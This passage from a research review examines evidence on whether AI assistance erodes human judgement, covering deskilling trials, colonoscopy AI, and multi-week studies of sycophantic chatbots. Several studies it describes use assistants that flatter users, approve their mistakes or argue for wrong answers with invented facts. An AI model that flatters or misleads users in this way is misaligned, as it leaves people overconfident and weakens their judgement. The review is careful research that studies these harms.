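The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but in the AI group even someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who had worked alone but only six of the 191 with AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six (d = 0.20), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

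People who had used the AI evidently did somewhat worse without it, perhaps partly because they stopped trying. In each experiment, the difference between groups in problems skipped was about half the difference in problems solved, so giving up could account for up to half of the latter. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary effort starts to feel slow after a run of instant answers, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of.

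In the repeated experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints and 89% among those who said they hadn't used it. The groups had done about equally well on a test at the start, but that test had just three easy problems, and people who ask for answers may be less interested in fractions to begin with. Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison doesn't prove that the difference was caused by how people used the AI.

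The session took about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. Adults do not forget how to multiply fractions in that time. The experiments show that people lost some practice and some willingness to try, and both might return after a few problems without help.

Other studies suggest that people often lose the benefit of AI when they stop using it, even if they end up no worse than before. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework did worse, and the effect lasted longer. That trial measured how much knowledge the students retained, so it is better evidence about memory than about reasoning.

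Together, the trials provide fairly strong evidence that people learn less when an AI gives them the answers, but weaker evidence that people lose judgement they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between using an existing skill and forming a new one. Trials can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Records of how people use AI cover far more people but do not show whether they learned anything. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

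### Doctors before and after AI

Evidence on people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it.

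HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. There were 795 earlier procedures and 648 later ones, according to The Hospitalist. If the earlier rate had held, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, as quoted by Healthcare in Europe.

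Unlike a sycophantic system, this AI corrected doctors on the spot by highlighting growths they had overlooked. If the decline is real, a habit of relying on the machine to look explains it much more easily than a lack of correction does.

But the decline may have another cause, because nobody assigned the procedures at random. Once the AI was available, doctors may have used it for some kinds of patient and not for others, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the unaided group. Budzyń and colleagues accounted for patients' age and sex, which would remove only part of that problem. The rate fell in every centre, but by very different amounts. Doctors found cancer in six of the earlier procedures and eight of the later ones, so there is no sign that they missed more cancers, but the numbers are too small to tell. At least one other long-term observational study of AI in colonoscopy found that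 doctors' detection held up.

Some people would accept the loss of skill even if it were certain. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that AI still spots more cancers overall, and asked whether it would matter if the doctors meant to oversee it put less effort into their own decisions. That depends partly on how often the AI fails or is unavailable. Spotting a growth is also mainly a visual skill, so a doctor could get worse at it without getting worse at weighing the arguments for an operation.

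### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people check what an AI tells them. They used seven questions like this one: if a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, how much is the pen? Most people first think of 20 cents, but the answer is 10 cents.

In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the AI got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and adopted 80% of the wrong answers they received.

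Shaw and Nave call handing over the thinking "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from offloading. A person who uses a calculator for one step of a problem and goes on reasoning is offloading, whereas surrendering judgement means adopting the AI's conclusion without examining it.

The 80% probably overstates how often people gave up their own reasoning. The AI's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, so many participants may have thought of 20 cents before they read it on the screen. In those cases, the AI confirmed their own mistake, much as a sycophantic one would have. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence, because it means people adopted wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

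Access to the AI also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with the AI rated their confidence at 77 on average and those without it at 65. Since the AI was right about half the time, its users got roughly 51% of the questions right overall, slightly more than people working alone. If we treat the confidence ratings as predictions of their scores, people overestimated themselves by about 26 percentage points with the AI and 20 without it.

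In a later experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who received neither money nor feedback. They still answered only 46% of the questions correctly when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% on a question they answered without AI. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

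That question without AI came at a random point for each participant, so it also gives a rough test of unaided judgement. In two experiments, participants with no time limit, payment or feedback got 47% and 42% of these questions right. People in the first experiment who never had an AI got 46%. This comparison gives little sign that a few minutes with the AI made people worse at reasoning alone, though it can't rule out a small effect because the samples differed. Participants seem to have checked less while the AI was available and then gone back to thinking for themselves when it wasn't.

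### Saying "I don't know"

Good judgement includes recognising when one doesn't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little online text mentions such details, so the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

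In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the researchers made the AI's answer appear automatically in a later experiment, the figures were 35% and 1%. In the groups with no money at stake, people without AI were right 28% of the time and people with it 9%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer that they had or could have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

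The same experiment tested whether money would make people more cautious. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing for typing "I don't know". Those without AI got 33% right and declined to answer 21%, so they lost about 8 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, so they lost about 38 cents.

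When the researchers repeated the experiment and reminded people of the stakes before every question, the AI group declined slightly more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without AI. In both experiments, people with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often and got more questions right than others with access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. That conclusion fits the results on the notebook kind of question.

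Sycophancy can't explain these results, because the AI answered without knowing what the participant thought. But the experiments measure little reasoning, since people can't work out the colour of a uniform they have forgotten. They measure whether people know the limits of their knowledge, under unusual conditions. A person who has found AI reliable on most questions has some reason to repeat its answer about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right, where answering would often be the better choice.

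The high ratings also don't prove that people mistook the AI's knowledge for their own. Participants rated their confidence in the answer, so they may have just trusted the source. Marcoccia and colleagues cite more relevant earlier research, in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things themselves.

### Brain recordings and surveys

Some of the most cited evidence for this position is also the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) studied people's brain activity as they wrote essays with an AI assistant, and described the harm from using one as "cognitive debt". The study was small, its final session was even smaller, and other researchers have published criticism of it. A difference in brain activity during a task also doesn't show that someone reasons worse afterwards. People's brains presumably work less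 hard when they use a calculator, but we would have to test their arithmetic to know whether it had suffered. Poor memory of an essay that AI helped to write wouldn't show worse reasoning either.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. The survey did not test whether their judgement had changed, and reporting less effort may not mean that it had. A lawyer who checks a draft contract may be checking the right clauses, even though she will probably report less effort than a lawyer who writes one from scratch.

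Michael Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more often offloaded more of their thinking and had weaker critical thinking. He measured something closer to reasoning, but his survey can't establish what caused what. Heavy use of AI might weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking might use AI more. Shaw and Nave found some support for the second explanation. In their first experiment, people who got less enjoyment from effortful thinking consulted the chatbot more often, and they presumably had that preference before the experiment.

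### How both arguments could be true

To learn from a mistake, people have to make an attempt and then find out that it was wrong. Handing over the thinking removes the first step, and an agreeable AI that approves a wrong answer removes the second. The arguments about offloading and missing correction could therefore both be right, and the same person might suffer both kinds of harm.

It is difficult to separate the harm of handing over the thinking from the harm of missing correction. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the AI had the right answers and everyone saw the correct solution after making an error, yet people with AI did worse when working alone. That counts against the idea that flattery is the only cause. But people with AI made fewer errors, so they had fewer chances to see one corrected. The programmers who used AI also met fewer errors, and they did worst on the questions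 about finding them. Someone who blames missing correction could cite both results as support.

An experiment could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of handing over the thinking by varying them independently. The AI would agree with some people's mistakes and correct other people's. Within each group, it would give some people finished answers and leave the work to the rest. After several weeks, everyone would judge new cases without AI, as would a group that had never used it. People given finished answers should judge worse if the harm comes from handing over the thinking, while people whose AI agreed with their mistakes should judge worse if it comes from agreement.

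| What the AI does | If only missing correction matters | If only handing over matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with mistakes and leaves the work to the user | Judgement suffers | Judgement holds up |
| Agrees with mistakes and supplies the answers | Judgement suffers | Judgement suffers |
| Corrects mistakes and leaves the work to the user | Judgement holds up | Judgement holds up |
| Corrects mistakes and supplies the answers | Judgement holds up | Judgement suffers |

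The first and last rows would separate the two arguments. If correction were all that mattered, people would lose nothing when their AI frankly told them they were wrong but did the work for them. The colonoscopy study comes closest to this case, though it lacked random assignment. If handing over the thinking were the only danger, people would lose nothing when their AI praised whatever they produced but left them to produce it. If people in both rows did worse than the group without AI, both arguments would be right, and making chatbots more candid would solve only part of the problem.

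## Whether judgement declines when nobody corrects it

The argument that judgement declines without correction rests on the premise that people's judgement stays accurate only if they find out when they are wrong. Psychological research on learning from experience, which began long before chatbots existed, suggests three possible outcomes for people when nobody corrects them. A teacher who marks essays alone for 20 years and never compares her grades with anyone else's may fail to improve, grow surer of her grades without improving, or become less accurate. The evidence is much stronger for some of these outcomes than for others.

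### How selection hides mistakes

The example of the personnel manager who never finds out how rejected candidates would have performed goes back to an account that Hogarth published with Hillel Einhorn in 1978. Studies had found that clinicians' predictions had little or no validity, and Einhorn and Hogarth wanted to explain how people could stay confident in such poor judgements.

Suppose a manager has 100 applicants for a job that 80 of them could do well. Her judgement is no better than chance, so she might as well pick 50 at random.

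| | Would do well | Would do badly | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 40 | 10 | How all 50 perform |
| Rejected | 40 | 10 | Nothing |

A manager hires 50 of 100 applicants. Forty of the hires do well, and she concludes that she is good at spotting talent. The people she rejected would have done equally well, but she can't discover this because she never sees how they would have performed. *Why Don't They Learn?*, a comment on managers' faith in their own intuition, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were correct. If she does, she will credit herself with 90 right decisions out of 100 (40 good hires and 50 rejections). She actually made 50, because only 10 of the people she rejected would have done badly.

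*Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) summarises Einhorn and Hogarth's mathematical model of this process. In the model, good results can come from the number of suitable applicants, the share of applicants hired, or what happens to people after they are hired. If a training course turns five of the manager's ten failures into successes, her success rate rises to 90% and she feels even more talented. A better judge may get less encouragement. Another manager, filling a difficult job that only 20 of 100 applicants could do, might hire 25 people and see ten of them do well. Her success rate is 40%, twice the 20% expected by chance, yet most of her hires fail.

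People who know their feedback is unreliable may still have good reason not to test their judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. They tip well, but the better service may be the reason. To test his judgement, he would have to serve some of them badly and give good service to some customers he expects to tip poorly. If his judgement was right, the test would cost him money, so he may reasonably decide not to run it.

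The model produced overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. Nothing in it gives reason to expect the judgement itself to deteriorate, because a manager who picks applicants at random chooses as well in her twentieth year as in her first. The overconfidence doesn't depend on flattery either. Whichever chatbot the manager uses, she doesn't see what became of the applicants she rejected, and an agreeable one would make things worse only if it replaced a colleague who might have asked about them.

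### Doctors and therapists over their careers

Doctors work for decades with patchy feedback. They usually hear about a patient who dies, but they may never learn that a patient who recovered would have done so faster on a different drug. If judgement needs correction to stay accurate, doctors' judgement should show some decline over a long career.

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles containing 62 evaluations of how doctors' age or years in practice related to what they knew or how well they treated patients.

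| As years in practice increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Performance fell on every measure | 32 |
| Performance fell on some measures and did not change on others | 13 |
| Performance rose, then fell | 2 |
| No association | 13 |
| Performance rose on some measures and did not change on others | 1 |
| Performance rose on every measure | 1 |

More experienced doctors rarely performed better in these studies. But the studies mostly compared older doctors with younger ones rather than following the same doctors through their careers. A 60-year-old doctor who performs worse than a 35-year-old colleague may have performed no better at 35.

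Outdated training could also explain much of the pattern. All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that older or more experienced doctors knew less, but three of the 12 tested what doctors knew about HIV and AIDS, which nobody had identified when the older doctors were students. In another, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as giving the drug lidocaine as a precaution. The older doctors had presumably learned about lidocaine when it was an accepted treatment, and their beliefs had become less accurate only because the evidence had changed. Reading new research would help such doctors more than having someone criticise their judgement.

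Only seven of the studies measured patient outcomes. Choudhry and colleagues considered the strongest to be one of 39,007 people admitted to hospital with heart attacks. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and how many the doctor treated, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be close to zero. A study of 454 doctors found that those with six to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care, which suggests that people improve for a while before any decline.

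Robert Fletcher, who co-wrote the review, told American Medical News (2005) that an older doctor can easily come to feel he is doing the right thing. Patients like such doctors for their experience and confidence, he said, but being liked doesn't replace knowing the evidence. His description resembles the worry about agreeable AI, since the doctor gets plenty of approval and little correction. But the review did not measure how much feedback doctors received, so it can't show that a lack of feedback caused the decline. It also acknowledges that qualities such as humanism and judgement, which are harder to measure than knowledge of the guidelines, might improve with age.

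In a study published in 2016, Simon Goldberg and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different generations by following 170 psychotherapists for an average of almost five years. They tracked patients' progress with questionnaires that the patients filled in. As the therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less on average, though some therapists got better and fewer patients dropped out early. This is good evidence that years of practice need not make people better at a skilled job, but only weak evidence that they get worse. Nobody varied how much correction the therapists received. The colonoscopy doctors' unaided performance appeared to fall much further, but a machine had been doing part of their work.

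### Forecasters who find out the next day

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated people psychologists have studied. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite research from the 1970s in which it rained 90% of the times that forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. In many other kinds of judgement, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time.

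Weather forecasters find out within 24 hours whether each day's prediction was right, and they are nearly perfectly calibrated. So are experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses, who also get quick feedback. Clinical psychologists may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed, and early studies found that practising psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students.

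*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared lawyers' estimates of their chance of achieving a goal they had set for a case with how the case ended. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with longer careers were no better calibrated. Lawyers do find out how their cases end, but this can take a long time, and the result also depends on the judge and the other side, so it is an imperfect test of the original estimate.

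The contrast between weather forecasters and clinicians fits the premise well, but feedback isn't the only difference between them. Larrick and Feiler point out that the weather is also more predictable than people. Traders can see from share prices every day whether they were right, but this doesn't help them predict the next change because there is almost nothing to learn.

Unpredictability explains why some experts are inaccurate, but it doesn't justify overconfidence. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated, although she can't predict any of the tosses. A political pundit could in principle do the same by saying that most elections are close to a toss-up. Many experts don't do this, which suggests that missing feedback harms calibration in particular. Larrick and Feiler report more direct evidence from research by David Armor and Aaron Sackett.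 People who got no feedback could greatly overestimate their own performance, but they became more modest when they expected to hear the truth immediately.

People can also stop improving when feedback is plentiful. Larrick and Feiler describe how performance levels off once a task no longer challenges the person doing it. Someone who plays tennis only against beginners sees where every ball lands, but after a few years she is probably about as good as she will ever be. To show that someone stagnated because an assistant flattered her, researchers would have to rule out that she had just stopped trying anything difficult.

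People can also learn from mistakes they didn't make themselves. Medical students, for example, learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anybody. Textbooks already contain this kind of correction, and a chatbot that agrees too readily may still pass some of it on.

### When only part of the feedback arrives

In 2007, Ebba Elwin and colleagues tested something like the hiring problem in the laboratory. People learned a decision task from experience, and some of them saw an outcome only when they decided to go ahead, just as a manager sees only the work of people she hires. This group later performed no worse than people who had seen every outcome. Elwin and colleagues concluded that people record the outcomes they see and fill in the missing ones from what they know about the task.

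This counts strongly against the idea that incomplete feedback always harms judgement. But filling in the gaps works only if the guesses are roughly right. A manager who assumes that everyone she rejected would have failed may still choose sensibly, but she will greatly overrate her record. Einhorn and Hogarth were mainly trying to explain this overconfidence.

When shopkeepers estimate demand from sales, missing feedback always biases their estimates downwards. If a shop has coats left at the end of the month, its manager knows how many customers wanted one, but if it sells out, she knows only that demand was at least as high as her stock. Suppose customers want 80 coats in half of the months and 120 in the other half, and she stocks the average, 100. She sells only 100 in the busy months, so her average sales are 90. If she therefore orders 90, she sells 90 in the busy months and her average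 falls to 85. Each order lowers the next one, until she is stocking barely more than 80.

A sensible manager would realise that some demand goes unseen once the rail is empty, and would not keep lowering their estimate indefinitely. But people do not seem to allow fully for this unseen demand. According to Larrick and Feiler, who did some of this research, people came to underestimate average demand even when they had training in supply chains and incentives to be accurate.

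Of the research on learning from experience, this comes closest to showing drift, and it suggests that which feedback is missing matters more than how much. A shopkeeper who received no sales figures would have no reason to keep lowering her orders. An agreeable chatbot responds to every plan, and its responses lean towards approval. If users treat that approval as evidence, they are like the shopkeeper who keeps selling out. If they ignore it, they are closer to the teacher who marks alone, and the likely harm is that they fail to improve.

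### What happens when someone supplies the correction

If a lack of correction makes people's judgement worse, correcting them should improve it. Health services have often tried this through audit and feedback, in which somebody reviews a doctor's records and shows her how her practice compares with a standard or with her colleagues' practice. The Cochrane review of this method, updated in 2025, covers well over a hundred trials. On average, the share of patients who receive the recommended care rises by a few percentage points, though results vary widely between trials. That gain is worthwhile in a large health service, but it is modest if correction is what keeps judgement sound.

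In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results from research on how feedback affects people's performance at all kinds of tasks. Feedback improved performance by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations, but in more than a third of the comparisons it made performance worse. They argued that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and does less good, or even harm, when it directs attention to the self. For example, telling a pupil that she forgot to carry the two lets her fix her sum, while telling her that she is bad at arithmetic, or brilliant at it, turns her attention to herself.

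Outcomes can also mislead. A doctor may choose the best treatment and still lose the patient, then abandon a good rule because of one unlucky result. Psychologists have found that when people predict uncertain events from several clues, telling them each result can make them less consistent, and so less accurate. Einhorn and Hogarth also noted in their 1981 review that training can improve calibration, but the benefit carries over poorly to other tasks.

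Overconfident people may not use correction even when it is available. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. In all three experiments, they seldom consulted it, did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. Sieck and Arkes think people neglected the equation partly because they trusted their own intuition so much.

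Someone whose confidence has come to exceed her ability may stop looking for the information that would lower it. Her judgement could then decline even though correction was available. This possibility matters more for the argument about agreement than the size of any average effect.

### Flattered chief executives

Few people receive as much agreement as the heads of large companies, and it comes from subordinates who want something from them. *Set Up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied American chief executives using surveys and company performance records. Executives who received more flattery, and whose colleagues more often conformed to their opinions, rated their own strategic judgement and leadership more highly. They were also less likely to change strategy when the company did badly, and its poor performance was more likely to persist.

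Shareholders, journalists and their own accountants could all tell the executives that the company was in trouble. The study suggests that flattery made the executives slower to act on the bad news, perhaps because someone who is sure of a strategy can always blame the market. If chatbots affect people in the same way, the landlord's eventual letter about the missing rent may not correct the tenant, who may read it and conclude that the landlord is being unreasonable.

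However, nobody assigned flatterers to executives at random. An executive who already thinks highly of his own judgement may drive away everyone but yes-men, and he would probably have stuck to a failing strategy even without them. Companies also perform badly for reasons unrelated to the person in charge. Finally, a chief executive hears the same flattery from many people who seem to have formed their opinions independently. That ought to be more convincing than praise from a single chatbot, although many users may not see it that way.

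### Whether people notice that an AI keeps misleading them

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied feedback in conversations with AI. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked on which day it was half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting.) Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, mostly for a minute or two each, and answered those questions again.

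Before each conversation, the researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, every assistant argued against whatever answer the participant had given, so that the researchers could see how much the assistant's record influenced the participant.

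The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer on that last question.

| Last question | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
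| Participant sure and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback relied on an assistant much more if it had been right before, but its record made no detectable difference to people who received none. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant that had misled them. Among the four rows, the best evidence that feedback caused the difference comes from the third experiment, which assigned feedback at random.

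On the last question in that experiment, the participant was right and the assistant was wrong, so the 67% is not a success for feedback. Two-thirds of the people who had learned to trust a reliable assistant let it talk them out of a correct answer. Feedback made people with the bad assistant less likely to give up a right answer, but it made people with the good assistant more likely to. Averaged over both groups, people gave up a right answer roughly four times in ten with or without feedback. Feedback taught them whether to trust their assistant, but it did not make them better at examining an argument.

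The first experiment also shows that confidence can rise without accuracy improving. On the last question, which participants had been unsure about, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues treat zero confidence as a coin toss, so these ratings correspond to about a 60% chance of being right before the conversation and 88% after it. The assistant argued for the truth only half the time on this question, so following it could not have made people more accurate on average.

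People who received no feedback could still partly tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, they rated the helpful assistant as wrong less often than the unhelpful one, and on questions they felt sure about, they resisted false claims more than true ones. But when they caught an assistant in an error, they didn't seem to trust it less the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

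Trust also began high. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and older participants, the assistant changed people's minds in 83% of its first disagreements with them, before it had any track record. Human advisers with the same task did so in 50%. This fits the premise that people fail to allow for a chatbot's faults, because they evidently deferred to it without waiting for proof of competence.

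These results concern how participants judged the assistant. The researchers did not test whether participants had become worse at answering questions alone. Each participant took part in a single session with no money at stake, and most were students. Somebody who uses the same chatbot for a year has many more chances to notice its mistakes, though often nobody ever tells them the correct answer.

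Over the first four questions, the researchers had each assistant agree with the participant twice and disagree twice, so the assistants were not sycophantic either. The unhelpful assistant endorsed two confident mistakes, as a flatterer would, but it also disagreed with two correct answers. A sycophant would have agreed all four times and so would have been right exactly as often as the participant.

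Constant agreement could make an assistant's unreliability harder to detect. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This is a reasonable rule for anyone who is usually right, since a good adviser will then usually agree. But under this rule an adviser who always agrees gets the highest rating, and the rule works worst for people whose own opinions are mistaken. Jones and colleagues balanced agreement and disagreement to keep this rule from affecting their results, so people may judge a sycophantic assistant's reliability even less well than participants judged the advisers in that study.

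The researchers also had another AI model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. When the assistant opened with flattery, the odds that it would change the participant's mind were about two and a half times as high, even after adjusting for the participant's starting position. However, the flattery was not randomly assigned, and Costello and colleagues found no such link between rapport and success when they argued people out of conspiracy theories. The assistants in this study were also contradicting the people they praised. If the link is real, praise makes people easier to persuade, whether towards a correct answer or away from one.

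## Whether the effects build up over weeks of use

An effect can last for weeks without building up. For example, people with a flattering chatbot might be slightly surer of themselves than people with a neutral one after one week, and by the same amount after three. The effect builds up only if that difference grows with use. Du and colleagues predict that it will. They expect affirmation to comfort people at first, and later to leave them dependent on the AI and less able to correct themselves. They had no data to test this, and most experiments on sycophancy have lasted less than an hour.

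### Three weeks of personal advice

The longest experiment on sycophancy itself is the main study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. In each topic, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could do harm. All three versions ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any cumulative effect had to come from changes in the participants.

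Before and after the three weeks, participants answered questions about their intellectual humility (roughly, their readiness to accept that they may be wrong). They also rated themselves against other people. If constant agreement gradually reduces self-doubt, humility should fall and self-ratings should rise.

The table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The intervals are rough, and assume about 340 people in each group.

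| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic AI (d) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | −0.23 to 0.07 |
| Leaning towards the AI for advice | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.05 |
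| Time spent with others | −0.03 | −0.18 to 0.12 |

Humility was almost identical in the two groups, and the small differences in self-ratings could be due to chance. People with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people whose AI challenged them, but no more certain than people with the neutral AI. Certainty did not rise from session to session. As in the experiments on quarrels, comparing the sycophantic AI only with a critical one would have made flattery look more harmful.

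This three-week trial is the best evidence so far against rapid drift. The interval for humility excludes a fall of 0.2 standard deviations but not one of 0.1. A fall of 0.1 every three weeks would add up to about 1.7 standard deviations in a year. Nothing suggests that humility would keep falling at a constant rate, but a three-week trial of this size could easily miss a slow decline that eventually mattered.

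Ibrahim and colleagues also did not score anybody's judgement against right answers. People may say they are as ready as ever to admit a mistake while making more mistakes or noticing fewer of them, and poor judgement may itself make their reports less reliable.

### Whom people turn to

The two clearest differences in the table are in how participants related to other people. Each week, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to close friends and family. On average, participants were still more inclined to go to people, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those with a sycophantic AI. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

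These effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would lean further towards AI advice about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But the effects are directly relevant to the premise that agreeable AI replaces people who would have objected. After three weeks of flattery, a woman may still judge as well as before, yet make worse decisions the following year because she has stopped asking the sister who tells her when she is being unfair. A test of humility at the end of the three weeks would not detect this.

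Nobody has yet shown that people stop asking others. Participants spent as much time with others as before, and the weekly question recorded whom they felt inclined to ask, not whom they actually asked. The sister may still give her opinion over dinner without being asked.

Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, although the researchers had preregistered it. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Ibrahim and colleagues think the difference arose because the sycophantic AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign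 how understood people felt, so the difference could have another cause.

The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, which is evidence that the effect lasts but not that it grows. Of the measures taken after each session, only people's sense that the AI understood them increased over time. It rose in both groups, and faster with the sycophantic AI. If this continued for a year, people might come to prefer the AI's advice much more strongly, but the increase might also level off.

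### Other trials that lasted weeks

Two longer trials measured dependence on chatbots, though neither varied how much the chatbot agreed. In the larger one, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less like a friend. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the most distant was cold and formal. A friendly AI can still tell people they are wrong, so the trial tested the effects of warmth rather than sycophancy.

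The appeal of the friendlier versions faded. After the first conversation, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the distant versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the advantage was four points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on average, and relied on the AI slightly more, which included acting on its advice. This sadness rose over the month with every version, and a little faster with the friendlier ones. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so it may not have been a steady build-up.

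The topic of conversation had a clearer cumulative effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more, and the difference grew from about seven points in the first week to ten in the fourth. If the same happens with ordinary chatbots, reliance may grow fastest on personal questions, where sycophancy is hardest to detect. The month of conversations did not measurably improve people's psychological or social health.

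In this trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, while people in the American trial felt more understood. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than friendliness does, but this is only a guess because the two teams used different models and asked different questions.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and somebody who is becoming lonely for other reasons may well talk for longer. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes only part of this problem, and they had no comparison group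 without a chatbot.

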